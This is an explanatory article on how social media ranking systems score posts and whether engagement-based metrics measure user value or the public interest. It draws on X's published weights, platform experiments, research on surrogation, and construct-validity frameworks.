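# Measuring whether a ranking system serves the public interest

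## What ranking systems optimise and what "public interest" can mean

A ranking system is software that decides which items a person sees and in what order. Social media feeds, search engines and video recommenders all contain one. A search engine starts from a query that the user types, but a recommender usually has none, since nobody can search for news they have not yet heard of. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, add that recommenders tend to personalise their results much more than search engines do. Both have to choose what to put first from far more material than anyone could look at.

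A ranking system sorts items by a number. Engineers build that number from quantities they can measure or predict, and their company judges its success by other numbers. Whether the system serves the public interest depends on what these numbers are and on what "public interest" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### From candidate posts to an ordered list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and the documentation released with it in May (X, 2026) describes how the feed chooses posts. When someone opens the feed, the software collects recent posts by accounts they follow, along with posts by accounts they don't follow that a machine-learning model matches to their past activity. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by authors they have blocked. A second model uses the person's history of likes,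 replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, reporting it or muting its author. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number, adds up the results for each post, ranks the posts by their totals and keeps those at the top. A final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

Written as a formula, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

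score(u, i) = w₁ · P(action₁ | u, i) + w₂ · P(action₂ | u, i) + … = Σₖ wₖ · P(actionₖ | u, i)

Here P(actionₖ | u, i) is the estimated probability that user *u* takes action *k* on seeing item *i*, and wₖ is the ranking weight for that action. Facebook's feed works in much the same way. According to Meta, it feeds thousands of pieces of data about users and posts into more than 100 prediction models and combines the predictions into a "relevance score". Some of those models predict things other than actions, such as whether the user would call a post worth their time or whether the post is likely to be problematic. These predictions can also be weighted and added to the sum.

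On 13 August 2026, X published the weights its ranking system uses. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not a count of how many people have taken it, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

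Platforms often adjust the sum further. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a full ranking function often has hundreds of such extra terms and modifications. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven large platforms, and it remains one of the better guides to what companies do in practice.

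A made-up example shows how much a single weight can affect a ranking. A system is ranking three posts for one person's feed: a friend's holiday photo, a quarrel among neighbours about a new bike lane, and a guide to claiming a heating grant. For each post, it predicts whether the person would like it, reply to it, and answer "yes" if a survey asked whether it was worth their time. A like has a weight of 1 and a "yes" has a weight of 0.5, while the weight on replies varies.

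| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("worth my time") | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.70 (2nd) | 0.54 (1st) |
| Bike-lane quarrel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.00 (1st) | 0.36 (3rd) |
| Heating-grant guide | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.57 (3rd) | 0.49 (2nd) |

The quarrel ranks first when the reply weight is above 5 and last when it is below about 3.9. The posts, the person and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both cases.

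*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, distinguishes estimating how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. Engineers can check a forecast against what users go on to do, but they can check a weight only after someone has said what the weights are supposed to achieve. Companies still revise the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed after an earlier code release. The weights that X published in August put a reply at 5, down from 13.5. In July the company had also begun to favour posts between people who follow each other, a choice that better forecasts of replies could not have settled. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, explained that replies had come to feel "more like a battleground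 with people you don't recognize" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

### Six kinds of signal

Likes and replies are only some of the things a company can count. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available measurements into six kinds.

Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent viewing. Retention is how often users choose to come back, which companies usually measure as daily or monthly active users. A quality score rates an item on something with a clear good or bad direction, such as spam, toxicity or informativeness, and doesn't depend on who is looking at the item. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a simpler rule of thumb. One such rule could use the ratio of a website's popularity on Facebook to its popularity on the internet as a whole,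 which is among the data that Meta lists.

An item-level survey asks about one item, such as whether it was worth the user's time. Platforms show these questions to a small random sample and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. A user-level survey asks about the whole experience or the person's general attitudes, such as whether they are satisfied with the service, whether anyone has bullied them on it in the past week, or how they feel about their life. User controls let people change what they will see later by following, blocking, muting or pressing "show less".

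The line between engagement and controls is partly a matter of convention. A like affects later rankings, as a control does, but Cunningham and colleagues class it as engagement because other people can see it and because it does not directly set what appears in the feed. They class reporting a post as a control, even though a report does not always change anything for the person who files it. By these definitions, X's formula already includes more than engagement, because it gives negative weights to mutes, blocks and reports.

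A more important difference is whether a signal belongs to an item or to a person. Clicks, quality scores, survey answers about a post and presses of "show less" all belong to particular items, so a model can predict them for each item and the predictions can go directly into the sum. Retention and general satisfaction belong to people. A user who comes back tomorrow has seen hundreds of posts, and the data don't show which of them was the reason for the return. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, calls the causal effect of seeing one item on a user's long-run return its "retentiveness", and points out that it can't be observed directly, only inferred from experiments. The same is true of an item's contribution to someone's well-being or knowledge of politics. Ranking systems therefore rely heavily on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones that are slow,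 costly or impossible to observe.

### Four things "maximise" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a number, such as clicks, engagement or time spent, can serve as a platform's objective.

| Level | What people use the number for | Typical numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-line metric | A company or a large team judges its success by it | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
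| Holdout metric | A team shows what its work added over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch metric | Staff decide after a test of a week or two whether to release a change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking function | The software sorts items by it | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

"The platform maximises clicks" might mean that executives have set a target for total clicks, that a team earns its bonus by getting more clicks than a comparison group over half a year, that engineers release whatever raises clicks in a two-week test, or only that predicted clicks have a large weight in the score. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company may give clicks a large weight because it believes this brings people back, and drop the weight as soon as it learns otherwise.

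In Cunningham's account, company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it, but individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure. Most listed platforms report their number of active users every quarter, while Cunningham knew of none that publishes a figure for total engagement. A critic who says that a feed maximises engagement may therefore be right about the ranking function, even if an executive who denies it is right about the company's main metric.

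A company can measure social good without optimising for it. For example, it can track the share of views that go to abusive posts and publish the figure every quarter, even if the ranking score has no term for abuse and no one checks the figure before a launch. The feed changes only when someone changes the ranking function, and staff mostly base that decision on launch metrics.

### Experiments, holdouts and standard deviations

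Launch and holdout metrics both come from controlled experiments, in which the company randomly assigns users to either the new version or the old one. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. This method works less well on social media, where users affect one another. If a new ranking rewards angry posts and people start to write more of them, users on the old version will read those posts too, and the measured difference will understate the effect.

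A holdout is a group of users who stay on the old version for months or even years. Twitter, for instance, had kept 1% of its users on an unranked feed since 2016. A longer test can reverse an early result. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality scores in its formula. After a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall, according to results Cunningham and colleagues collected from leaked documents and later reporting. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured dropping the quality scores.

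Researchers compare effects on different scales by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much a quantity varies across people. If satisfaction scores run from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20, most people score within 20 points of the average. An effect of 0.05 SD is then one point, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01 SD. Ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 SD within six months, which makes it hard in practice to use social outcomes to guide ranking decisions.

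### Three meanings of "public interest"

None of this determines what a ranking system should achieve. "Public interest" can mean at least three things, and people who use the phrase do not always say which they mean.

"Public interest" can mean benefit to the user, who might learn something from the feed, enjoy it, keep up with friends or be better off in some other way. Even this benefit can be hard to define. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and that person wants to watch dieting videos. Respect for the user's choices then conflicts with concern for their health.

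The public interest can also include a ranking's effects on people other than the users who see it. Stray and colleagues count everyone affected by a design choice as a stakeholder. For recommenders, that includes people who make content and people who do not use the service at all. A musician whose songs are never recommended has a stake in the ranking. So does a man without an account if thousands of strangers are reading a false rumour about him, even if they enjoy reading it.

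The third meaning concerns democratic functions, such as an informed public and peaceful disagreement. These are properties of a population more than of any person in it. For example, whether most voters know what the council is about to decide matters much more than whether any one voter does. Theories of democracy differ on what exactly a democracy needs from its media.

The three meanings can lead to different judgements of the same post. In the bike-lane quarrel, again, a user scrolling past may find the post tiresome and say in a survey that it was not worth their time. The neighbours' insults upset the cyclist. But the post may also be the only place where residents learn that the council votes on Tuesday. A ranking built on user satisfaction would place it low, while one built on informing voters might well place it high. Democratic functions can also conflict with one another, since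 the same thread could inform the town and leave its two camps angrier than before.

Stray and colleagues trace some of these tensions to a trade-off between individual and societal values, and note that individual values often concern the shorter term. Entertaining posts may satisfy a user immediately, but informative ones may do more good over time, both for the user and for a society that needs informed members.

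The designer of a metric has to choose one of these meanings, because user satisfaction and voter knowledge will sometimes move in opposite directions. Until the designer has chosen, it makes little sense to ask about construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the idea behind it. A company could measure all three and add them up, much as it adds up likes and replies, but the sum would need weights. Those weights would set how much user satisfaction makes up for a given amount of voter ignorance, which no experiment can determine. Companies tend to describe their own aims in terms of benefit to the user. Meta gives Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable", and it treats sharing a post as a sign that the person found it valuable.

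## How engagement came to stand for value

When Meta takes a share as a sign that someone found a post valuable, it relies on a series of substitutions. Each replaces one quantity with another that is easier to obtain, and each depends on an assumption. A feed that served society well would start with the posts that do the most good, but nobody can observe how much good a post does. Companies therefore consider benefit to the user instead. They can't observe that either, so they take return visits as evidence of it. Return visits can't be tied to particular posts, so engineers use clicks, likes and viewing time. Because the ranking system has to choose posts before anyone has clicked on them, it uses predictions of those actions.

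### From social good to a predicted click

User benefit can stand for social good if a feed that is good for each of its users is also good for everyone else. Measuring only user benefit leaves out effects on other people, which economists call externalities. A feed that omits the bike-lane quarrel, for example, may please every resident but let the council vote with no one watching.

Return visits can stand for user benefit if people come back because the last visit was worth it and would otherwise stay away. That is a fair assumption about restaurants, but a weaker one about a service that people open out of habit, or because their friends and customers are there and nowhere else. It is more plausible for Netflix than for most services, since a subscriber who stays keeps paying. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) treat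 engagement as a strong proxy for satisfaction and retention, and so for the value of recommendations to the company. They expect higher retention to reflect some gain for customers too, but they decline to say how much, because that depends on why people stay.

Engagement can stand for retention if the posts that people act on are the ones that bring them back. Companies want to know which mix of ranking weights brings back the most people, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed way to find out. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each must be large and long, so a company can test only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they are biased in ways nobody can fully remove. Keen users comment more and return more whatever the feed contains, so comments appear to cause returns even when they don't.

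Practitioners rely on rules of thumb. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper tended to agree that active engagement does more for retention than passive engagement, so a long comment counts for more than a short one, and following an author or saving a post for more than a glance. X's weights from August 2026 look broadly similar. Antipov lists 5 for quoting a post or sending it in a private message, 4 for following its author, 0.4 for opening it and 0.05 for opening a photo or video. Some of this difference only compensates for rarity, since an action that few people take needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The weights are not settled either. NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, found that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the formula Twitter released in 2023; by August 2026 it was worth five.

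Finally, predicted engagement can stand for actual engagement if people keep behaving as they have. According to Cunningham, the best predictors are often simple: how often this user has engaged with similar posts, and how often other users have engaged with this one. X has relied on such histories more than most. PPC Land reported that, with its January 2026 code release, X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, so that the model estimates relevance from a user's past likes, replies and shares. But an earlier version of the system ranked the feed where that past engagement took place, so someone who has never come across a post about the council has had no chance to show interest in one.

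Four fairly good substitutions can add up to a poor one. Suppose that each quantity has a correlation of 0.7 with the next, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. If the errors at the different steps have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between the first quantity and the last is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. If the errors are related, it can be lower still. For any three quantities A, B and C,

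r(A, C) ≥ r(A, B) · r(B, C) − √[(1 − r(A, B)²) · (1 − r(B, C)²)]

With two correlations of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so a positive relationship is no longer guaranteed after only two steps. Posts like the guide to claiming a heating grant can be overlooked as a result. A reader who follows the guide, gets the money and closes the app has gained a good deal but left almost no trace of that gain in the data.

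### The case for engagement

Companies still have good reasons to use engagement. Every visit produces it at almost no cost, while surveys reach only a small sample and paid raters have to read each post. Engagement also reflects differences between users. A quality score for a chess lesson is the same for a beginner and a grandmaster, but their clicks will soon differ. Predicting engagement is also, as Cunningham notes, a well-defined technical problem on which engineers have made steady progress, whereas a judgement that an article is informative is much harder to check. Bestseller lists and music charts have long ranked by popularity too.

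In the Netflix study, Zielnicki and colleagues, all of whom have worked for the company, built a statistical model of what two million American users choose from about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16% if it picked titles at random. Most of the gain over random picks therefore comes from matching titles to people rather than from identifying popular ones. The researchers also ran an experiment that randomly varied which categories of titles Netflix recommended. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

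One study found that recommending a title triples an average user's chance of watching it. The study also compared a user whom the system chose to show a recommendation for a title with an average user who didn't see one. About 51% of the difference in their chances of watching exists because the first user was already likelier to watch the title. Another 42% arises because the system finds people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

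Engagement can also be defended on principle, as a measure of revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want rather than what they say when asked. Someone who tells a survey that they want more documentaries may spend the evening watching cooking contests, and it isn't obvious that the survey answer better reflects what they want. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the argument simply when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes him as assuming that "if something is valuable, people will do it more". On this view, a company that overrules people's clicks in the name of quality is being paternalistic, and Cunningham reports that engineers often say so.

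The argument has also been politically convenient. Critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting staff judge which topics were "trending", and the company replaced many projects that involved human judgement with automatic ones. By 2020, according to Cunningham, it was telling engineers on the news feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk only about what users prefer. Asking users directly what they want is also difficult. X has built many prototypes with sliders and written prompts for adjusting the feed, but its head of product doubted in June 2026 that people can express their preferences that way, as reported in Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

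Still, revealed preference is somewhat weaker evidence of value on a feed. Economists trust choices most when the chooser gives something up, usually money. Zielnicki and colleagues point out that once people have subscribed to Netflix, each film costs them nothing, so there are no prices to show how much they value it. Feed users do give up time, but they choose among posts the ranking system has selected, and they have to click before they know what they are getting. Zuckerberg's assumption may well be true of most things people do often, but a company would still need some way to recognise the exceptions.

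### Ranked feeds against chronological feeds

The best evidence for engagement comes from experiments that give some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. In a ten-day test in 2018, users with a mostly chronological Facebook feed spent 3% less time on it, and their time was still falling when the test ended. Longer experiments in 2020, whose results Guess and colleagues published in 2023, found that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

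Ranking by engagement increases time spent much more than return visits. Cunningham estimates the long-run gain at 10% to 99% in time spent and 1% to 9% in daily active users. A company that judged its ranked feed by time spent would therefore rate it much more highly than one that counted returning users. The published results from 2020 don't include daily active users.

These comparisons are sound within their limits, but engagement may explain less of the difference than it appears to. The ranked feeds were the full commercial versions, which used quality scores and many other factors besides predicted engagement. When Facebook users switched to the chronological feed in 2020, the share of what they saw that came from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, presumably because the ranked feed had been demoting such posts. Most of the chronological feeds also kept some quality filters and rules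 on variety, so the experiments compare two bundles of features. They also don't test engagement against a stronger alternative, such as a feed ranked by survey answers, but only against feeds ordered by time of posting, which are easy to beat.

The experiments also measured only the people reading the feed. Authors and friends stayed on the ranked version and kept writing for it. If everyone had switched, authors would have received different numbers of likes and replies, and some would have changed how much they posted or what they posted about. Cunningham thinks that counting these network effects would make the advantage of ranking larger. That may be right for total activity, but engagement ranking can also drive authors away. Cunningham thinks Facebook drove away its best authors, partly by letting copied posts spread, and that they took their work to Instagram, YouTube, Twitter and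 TikTok. Most people post unpaid, so a company can't easily buy that work back.

A fall in time spent is hard to interpret. People with a chronological feed can scroll to the last post they have already read and know they have caught up, which a ranked feed rarely allows. The 20% drop in time spent probably includes some time that people would have enjoyed and some that they were glad to have back, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

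### YouTube's change of metric

A company can change the proxy it uses. YouTube used to rank videos largely by clicks. Viewers see only a title and a thumbnail image before they click, so clicks reward videos for how appealing those are. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with good-looking apples that have no taste. In 2012 YouTube began to combine clicks with watch time, the number of minutes people watch. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more viewers came back.

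Watch time is also a flawed measure of value, because people can watch something for an hour and regret it. YouTube later added surveys that asked viewers what they thought of a video and which good qualities it had. By 2019 its engineers had described a system that ranked videos using both engagement and "satisfaction objectives", which included predicted answers to such surveys. The company also lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time fell for a few weeks as a result, then recovered.

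YouTube could tell that watch time was an improvement because retention, which was slower to measure but closer to what the company cared about, rose. It could not check in the same way whether retention reflected benefit to viewers, because it had no independent measure of how much good the videos did to the people who came back for more. Replacing a proxy with a better one works as long as someone can measure, at least occasionally, what the proxy stands for.

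### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Someone also has to remember that the number is a proxy. Accounting researchers call it "surrogation" when managers forget this and treat a measure as if it were the thing it was supposed to represent. For instance, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to believe that the customer survey score is their happiness.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012). They found that managers tended to make decisions as though the measure were the company's strategy, even when maximising the measure worked against that strategy. Paying managers according to the measure made this worse, though paying them on several measures instead of one reduced the extra effect. The tendency persisted after the researchers removed the payments, and when chasing the measure meant giving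 up other gains, so greed alone didn't explain it. In a follow-up the next year, managers who had helped to select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, but only taking part in discussions about the strategy didn't seem to help.

Later experiments looked at how the belief forms. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people whose pay depends on a single measure first make decisions that favour it and then change their minds about how much it matters, possibly to feel consistent. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both effects. Paul Black, Tom Meservy, Tayler and Jeff Williams (2021) showed that no incentive is needed. Managers began to surrogate on a measure just because they had been given it, even after hearing that it counted no more than others towards their pay.

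Choi, Hecht and Tayler argue that people swap a hard question for an easy one without noticing. This requires a goal that is hard to grasp and a measure that is always at hand, and user value and a daily dashboard of active users fit that description well. The experiments were about business decisions in general and did not study people who run feeds, so they make surrogation at a platform likely but don't prove that it happened at any particular one. Tayler and Michael Harris argue that it did happen at the American bank Wells Fargo, where the number of products sold per customer replaced the strategy of building long relationships, and that this led to a scandal over fraudulent accounts.

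Some executives may even want employees to treat the measures as the strategy. In a study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that senior staff deliberately designed dashboards to have this effect on the people below them. This can be useful if the measures are good, because each engineer doesn't have to reconsider what the company is for. It also means that the people who use a metric every day are often not the ones who know its weaknesses.

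### Stated goals and internal targets in 2026

The number of active users remains the usual measure for comparing platforms. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) illustrates the competition X faces by comparing its 125 million daily mobile users in January with 141.5 million for Threads, Meta's rival service. Time spent has become harder to defend as a measure, mainly because of lawsuits over harm to young users.

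In the Los Angeles trial, a young woman sued Meta and Google over what their platforms had done to her as a child, and her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's own documents. A 2015 email gave a goal of raising time spent by 12% the following year, according to Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*. Another document recorded a goal of getting 10-year-olds to spend more time on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13, according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’*. In a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury in March and quoted in Lee (2026), *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been a major engagement goal but said that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017.

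The later documents are harder to interpret. A 2022 list of "milestones" shows average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Lanier contrasted these documents with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he didn't give Instagram's team goals for increasing time spent. Zuckerberg replied that time was a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, the Daily Journal reported. He also called it a way to measure progress against competitors and said that Meta now concentrates on "utility and value", according to the news station KQ2.

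Both sides could be partly right. A milestone can be a forecast or a target, and a company can stop setting its teams goals for time spent while its leaders keep watching the figure. But "utility and value" is a construct, which means nobody can observe it directly, so Meta still needs some number to judge whether it is succeeding. If that number is minutes per day, the goal has changed mostly in name. Meta could settle the dispute by publishing the measure if it uses a survey or something else instead.

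The Los Angeles case ended with both companies liable and an award of $6 million (Fortune, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to settle with the American states for $17 billion, subject to court approval. According to the privacy group EPIC, the terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can raise. The settlement therefore treats more time as something to prevent, at least for these users.

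X's stated goal deals directly with this objection. In a January post quoted in Bizz Buzz's *New X algorithm in 7 days* (2026), its owner, Elon Musk, wrote, "The goal is to maximise unregretted user-seconds," repeating a phrase he had used before. In principle this is better than measuring time alone, because it excludes the minutes people wish they had spent differently. But X would need to know which minutes those are, and none of the weighted actions that Antipov lists from the August code is a report of regret. The closest are muting or blocking an author, filing a report and pressing "not interested", all of which carry penalties. Someone can regret an hour spent on other people's quarrels without doing any of these.

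X keeps adjusting these numbers. Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, shows that the penalty itself grew from −43.2 to −55.72, which looks like a move towards Musk's goal, but the weight on a like grew proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708.

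## Does the metric measure the concept? Engagement put to the test

Raising X's penalty for "not interested" doesn't show whether the score has come any closer to what users value or regret. Testing this requires comparing the score with evidence that didn't go into it. Psychologists and political scientists have long had methods for doing this with concepts such as intelligence and ideology, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) adapted them for people who build software.

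### From a construct to a number

Researchers have to infer a construct such as user value or an informed public from things they can observe. The rule or equation that connects the two is called a measurement model, and it always contains assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach begin with an easy case, in which someone measures a person's height several times with a ruler:

reading = true height + error

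If height measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors cancel out over many readings, and the average approaches the true height. But on dating sites, both men and women exaggerate their height, men more than women, so the average of a million reports would be precise but wrong.

Engagement resembles the dating sites more than the ruler. Whether someone likes or replies to a post depends partly on what the post is worth to them, partly on other things that make people act, such as anger or habit, and partly on chance:

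engagement = effect of value + effect of everything else + chance

A platform with a billion users can average out random variation in clicks, but more data doesn't remove the effect of anger or habit, which influence new clicks as much as old ones.

The consequences can be serious when designers overlook that middle term. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra help. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted who would cost the most. Cost was a poor measure of illness, however well the software predicted it, because Black patients had often had less access to care than equally ill white patients and so had cost less. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

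### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time, as long as the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A ranking system has the same problem if its classifier rates an article as informative in March and uninformative in April. But some changes in a measure reflect real changes, such as a person's interest in football posts, which may well double during a World Cup.

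A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds, all of them matters of degree.

| Kind of validity | Question | Ranking example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A score for trustworthy sources should not put a celebrity gossip site above the national weather service |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A score for political information that counts only mentions of national politicians misses the council's vote on the bike lane |
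| Convergent | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same construct? | Predicted answers to "was this worth your time?" should match what users say in long interviews |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | A toxicity score that rises whenever friends swear in fun is partly a measure of swearing |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | A satisfaction score should help to predict who cancels a subscription |
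| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | If local news teaches people about the council, a score for how well a feed informs voters should rise when they follow a local paper |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A score based on a site's reputation may keep a new local paper from ever finding readers |

Content validity also depends on how a measure combines its components. Most ranking functions add them up, which assumes that enough of one component can make up for any amount of another. A post that threatens someone can score well if enough people are likely to enjoy it. A designer who wouldn't accept that result in a single case should probably not use a plain sum.

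Clicks have predictive validity as a measure of value only if they predict something else that value should affect, such as whether people would pay to keep the service. This is easy to confuse with the test engineers usually run, which is whether a model can predict clicks it hasn't seen before. A model could predict every click correctly even if clicks were unrelated to value.

A test of convergent validity is only as good as the measure used for comparison. Likes and replies may correlate because people both like and reply to provocative posts, so a company that checks one against the other may be reassured without good reason.

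### Disputes about metrics and disputes about values

Some constructs are "essentially contested", which means that people understand them in several ways, some of which conflict. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. They discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that software of this kind can't meet both standards if the groups' reoffending rates differ. The two sides disagreed about what fairness is, though they argued in terms of statistics. Jacobs and Wallach object that putting a choice between definitions of fairness into mathematical language hides it from the people it affects most.

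"User value" and "informed public" are contested in the same way, as is the "polarization" that many studies of feeds try to measure. One way to recognise a dispute about values is to ask whether perfect data would settle it. Suppose two analysts agree that a post is valuable if the reader is glad to have seen it, but one wants to ask straight away and the other the next day. They can try both and see which answers are more reliable. But if one cares about readers' enjoyment and the other about what voters know, they will still disagree even with perfect data.

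Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to say which definition of a concept they are using, but don't think everyone has to agree on one before measuring it. If a designer defines "valuable" as "what people click on", engagement measures value by definition, and no evidence could count against that claim. The claim is testable only if value means something separate from behaviour, such as what people say they want when they stop to think.

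### Twitter's ranking against users' stated wants

Engagement has face validity, since people tend to click on things that interest them, and the totals are stable because there are so many clicks. Convergent and discriminant validity are harder to establish. One of the most careful attempts is an audit of Twitter.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the person feel, and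 whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also asked how far left or right the tweet leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side.

The study used the chronological set to separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices. Earlier studies had found that angry posts attract more engagement, but someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered.

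The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. If anger scores followed a bell curve, its average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Reading them made people feel worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD.

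The algorithm's tweets left readers slightly happier (by 0.12 SD), but also angrier (by 0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds for retention and unhappy users might not return.

Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. Among political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 SD. Engagement therefore has weak convergent validity as a measure of what people say they want, and for political tweets it goes in the opposite direction. Its discriminant validity looks poor too, since the ranking increased anger, in SDs, about eight times as much as it increased the share of tweets people wanted.

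Some of this may be due to other parts of the system. Twitter's feed could include tweets by strangers, for example, while the chronological set could not, and people may dislike political tweets from accounts they didn't choose to follow. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers got similar results for the tweets' emotions and politics when they asked the language model GPT-4 to rate the tweets, so that part of the result doesn't depend on readers' own judgements.

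How people feel just after reading a tweet also differs from what they come to believe. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization in their three-month experiments with chronological feeds. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

### A feed built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored the roughly 20 tweets in each person's survey: 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to. The feed kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

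Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. It also didn't make readers feel any better about either side than the engagement-based feed did. The feed was more pleasant partly because people heard less from those who disagree with them, which may be good for users but bad for democratic debate.

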